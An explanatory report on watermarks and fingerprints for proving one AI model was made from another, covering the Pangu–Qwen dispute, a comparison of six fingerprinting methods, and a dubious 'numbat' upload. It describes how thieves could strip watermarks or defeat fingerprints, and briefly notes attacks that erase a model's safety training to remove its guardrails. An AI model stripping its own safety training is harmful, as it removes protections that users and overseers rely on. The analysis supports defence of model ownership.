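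The tests also did not cover deliberate removal. A thief who suspected a watermark could add random changes to the weights, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. A thief with copies from two servers could subtract one from the other and see exactly where the marks differed. Marking many layers would make removal harder, but this evidence does not show that the 0.1-second watermark is permanent.

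### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model that it said it had developed itself. Four days later a group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had made it from Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model. Anyone could download both models, so the group could compare the weights directly.

Pangu is a mixture of experts. Parts of each layer consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B instead uses all its weights for every token. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by duplicating some of its blocks and training the result further, which is called upcycling. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had made Pangu by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B.

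The researchers compared summary statistics of the models' weights rather than individual weights. Every layer has four matrices that control attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix and plotted it layer by layer, which gave one curve for each of the four types of matrix. They then measured how closely the shapes of two models' curves matched, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

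Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four types, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave very similar curves for models known to share an origin, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged its team had referred to other developers' open-source code. Reusing published code is common and does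 not involve copying weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two curves can match closely just by both rising with depth. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.99. A score of 0.927 therefore means little without knowing how often independently trained models score as high. Yoon and colleagues did not give an error rate, and their twelve models make only 66 pairs. They also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed this variation to shared training methods as well as direct copying. If similar training methods can produce a correlation of 0.9 without copying, they might also produce one of 0.927.

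Part of Yoon and colleagues' argument is circular. They present the match between Pangu and Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei said it used to train Pangu, but this is proof only if Pangu did come from Qwen. They also write that Pangu's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but give no direct evidence. The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It gives Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and its reference list credits ProFlingo to the wrong people.

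The match was a good reason to ask Huawei for an explanation, but it did not establish copying, and Huawei's denial did not rule it out. Training records would be much better evidence. A model trained from scratch begins as random numbers, so Huawei could let an independent examiner compare the earliest saved versions of its model with Qwen. If the allegation were true, the main offence would probably be the false claim of originality, since Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for others to use and adapt.

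Suspicions that one model was copied from another are common. *FNF* (2026) describes developers who copy someone else's weights, make superficial changes and then claim to have trained the model from scratch. Some add new layers before training further, which defeats comparisons that require both models to have the same shape.

### How often fingerprints are wrong

A useful fingerprint has to identify a descendant even after heavy alteration, without matching unrelated models. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for both abilities in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. They compared 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions, with 14 original models. This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. PCS was tested on slightly fewer pairs because it could not read the quantized files. A score of 0.5 or more counted as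 a match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights, position by position | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering does not change | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to sets of concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention to pairs of conflicting prompts | 0% | 71.4% |
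| TrFP | Changes in internal activity from layer to layer | 0% | 0% |

The three methods with high false-match rates use the same flawed measure of similarity. When Tang and colleagues applied it to two unrelated sets of random numbers, in the sizes that such tests typically use, it gave a score of 0.976 out of 1. A corrected formula gave 0.001. But even with the correction, seven real models with no common origin scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways.

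The table is somewhat unfair to AttnDiff. Its related pairs averaged 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a threshold well above 0.5 would probably have prevented many of the false matches.

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, feeds 200 texts to a model and records the hidden state, the model's internal list of numbers, after every layer. It measures how far each layer moves the hidden state relative to the state's length, so moving a state of length 10 by a distance of 2 gives 0.2. It also measures how that movement differs from the previous layer's and how far the state is from its starting point. These measurements don't depend on the order of the numbers in the hidden state, so a thief cannot defeat the method by shuffling the weights.

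Shuffling is an easy attack that leaves a model's answers unchanged, because the units inside a layer can swap places as long as their connections move with them. PCS relies on every weight being in its original place, so its score for a shuffled copy of Llama 3.1 fell to 0.04. The scores from the other five methods stayed above 0.99.

Heavy retraining and pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, made it harder to show that one model came from another. The scores below compare the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with models that other developers made from it.

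| Derivative of Llama 2 | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 370 million tokens of further training | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2, 13 billion tokens | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama, 500 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, 700 billion tokens | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

TrFP also averaged 0.88 for quantized models and 0.81 for the three ingredients of a merged one. These are good results, but its near-perfect scores after heavy retraining are odd, because quantization lowered the score more than 700 billion tokens of training did, even though it changes a model's behaviour far less. Something peculiar to Llama 2 may keep its scores high. Llama 2 was not among the seven families in the main test, so the test doesn't show how often unrelated models would match it. Even Llemma had only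 about a twentieth of the training that Huawei claimed for Pangu, which Tang and colleagues did not examine.

A fingerprint with a perfect score on 672 pairs of models could still have a false match rate of about 0.4%. The rate could be even higher because the same models appear in many of the pairs. At 0.4%, a search through 100,000 unrelated models on Hugging Face would wrongly match about 400 of them. A fingerprint is therefore safer for checking a model that someone already has reason to suspect than for searching through many models.

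Deliberate evasion is harder to measure. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models for 1,000 steps to make their TrFP scores as low as possible. This worked almost completely on the attacker's own test texts, but the scores on the owner's secret texts stayed above 0.5. Stronger attacks damaged the models without lowering those scores much further. The owner therefore has to keep the texts secret, but then outsiders cannot check an accusation based on them in a dispute. An independent examiner could hold the texts for both sides, and would not need the owner's model because TrFP reduces it to a file of less than 0.3 MB.

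Other natural features disappear more easily. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to identify a model's family from the internal pattern behind its refusals. The method was highly accurate on 76 derivatives and still worked after fine-tuning, quantization and merging. But it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, so it may fail on models whose makers deliberately erased that pattern to remove the guardrails.

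### Numbat and false claims of origin

People can also gain attention by falsely claiming that a model came from a famous developer. By 1 November 2026, an anonymous user, burner22, had posted a Hugging Face page called *numbat*, offering what they described as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The uploader claimed that it had about 14 trillion weights in 772 files, totalling 7.72 TB. Hugging Face showed 5,846 downloads in the previous month.

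The page gave several reasons to believe the claim, but none of them shows where the weights came from. One was that the name "numbat" appears in the Claude Code source that leaked in March, in a comment about removing a section "when we launch numbat". Thousands of people had read that code, and any of them could have borrowed the name. burner22 also said that the design matched what people would expect of such a model, but a forger would choose an expected design. The remaining reasons were that the files were consistent in size and format, but a short program can write random numbers in a consistent format.

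Hugging Face listed 6.8 trillion weights, less than half the number claimed, but the discrepancy is probably innocent. The files use a 4-bit format, which fits two weights in each byte. If the site counted each byte as one weight, the true number would be 13.6 trillion, close to the claim. The site's count is not evidence that the model is real either, because it is based on the declared dimensions and not on the data. A joke upload, *vacuum-16t*, was listed with 16.5 trillion weights even though it contains nothing.

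A better test would be to run the model. One filled with random numbers could only guess among the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give an average error of about

−ln(1 / 131,072) = 11.8

A trained model would have a far lower error. The small Qwen model in the compression experiments, for example, had an error of 3.28 on web text. But just holding 7.72 TB of weights would take about 97 GPUs with 80 GB each. Running the upload is also risky, because the suggested loading command executes the anonymous uploader's code. Examining a single file for the patterns that training leaves, such as rows of numbers that vary together, needs less hardware.

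Even a working model would not prove the claim, because it could be someone else's open-weight model presented as Anthropic's. Outsiders could detect that with a fingerprint, but they could not use one to confirm that the model came from Anthropic, because they have no Anthropic weights to compare it with. Only Anthropic could make that comparison, and the public would have to trust its result. The page gives no good reason to believe that Numbat came from Anthropic.

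A thief could also falsely claim to own a stolen model by adding a new watermark and presenting it as proof. Tang and colleagues cite research showing that some fingerprints are also vulnerable to false claims. An operator can protect itself by filing a dated record of its watermark or fingerprint with a third party before releasing the model.

### What proof of descent can and cannot do

Proof of descent is most useful for finding a leak. If an operator puts a different watermark in each copy, the watermark in a stolen file identifies the server or customer it came from. Mistral, for instance, had watermarked the copy that leaked as Miqu. Once the operator knows the source, it can fix the security flaw, change passwords or end a contract. The watermark doesn't identify the person responsible, because it would be the same whether an employee or an intruder took the copy.

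A fingerprint cannot show whether one model was made from another or both were made from the same base. Tang and colleagues counted all the members of a family as related, so two models fine-tuned separately from the same base would match even if neither copied the other. Mistral built Miqu on Llama 2, so a resemblance between Miqu and another Llama 2 derivative would not show that either came from the other. For a distilled model, comparing weights would normally identify the base model its developer started with, not the teacher model whose answers it was trained on.

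In court, the operator must show that one model was made from the other and that the copying broke a law or contract, but many licences allow people to alter a model and publish the result. Copyright in weights is doubtful, so the operator may do better to rely on a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law. Proof of origin would still matter, because without it a defendant could say that the two models were similar by coincidence. With proof, the operator could also persuade a hosting site to remove a file or warn a company against buying a stolen model.

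Proving that one model was made from another does not retrieve the copies, and people who have saved the files can keep using them after a court has decided who made the original. A watermark is also useful only if someone finds the copy and examines it, which may never happen if a government or company uses a stolen model only on its own machines.
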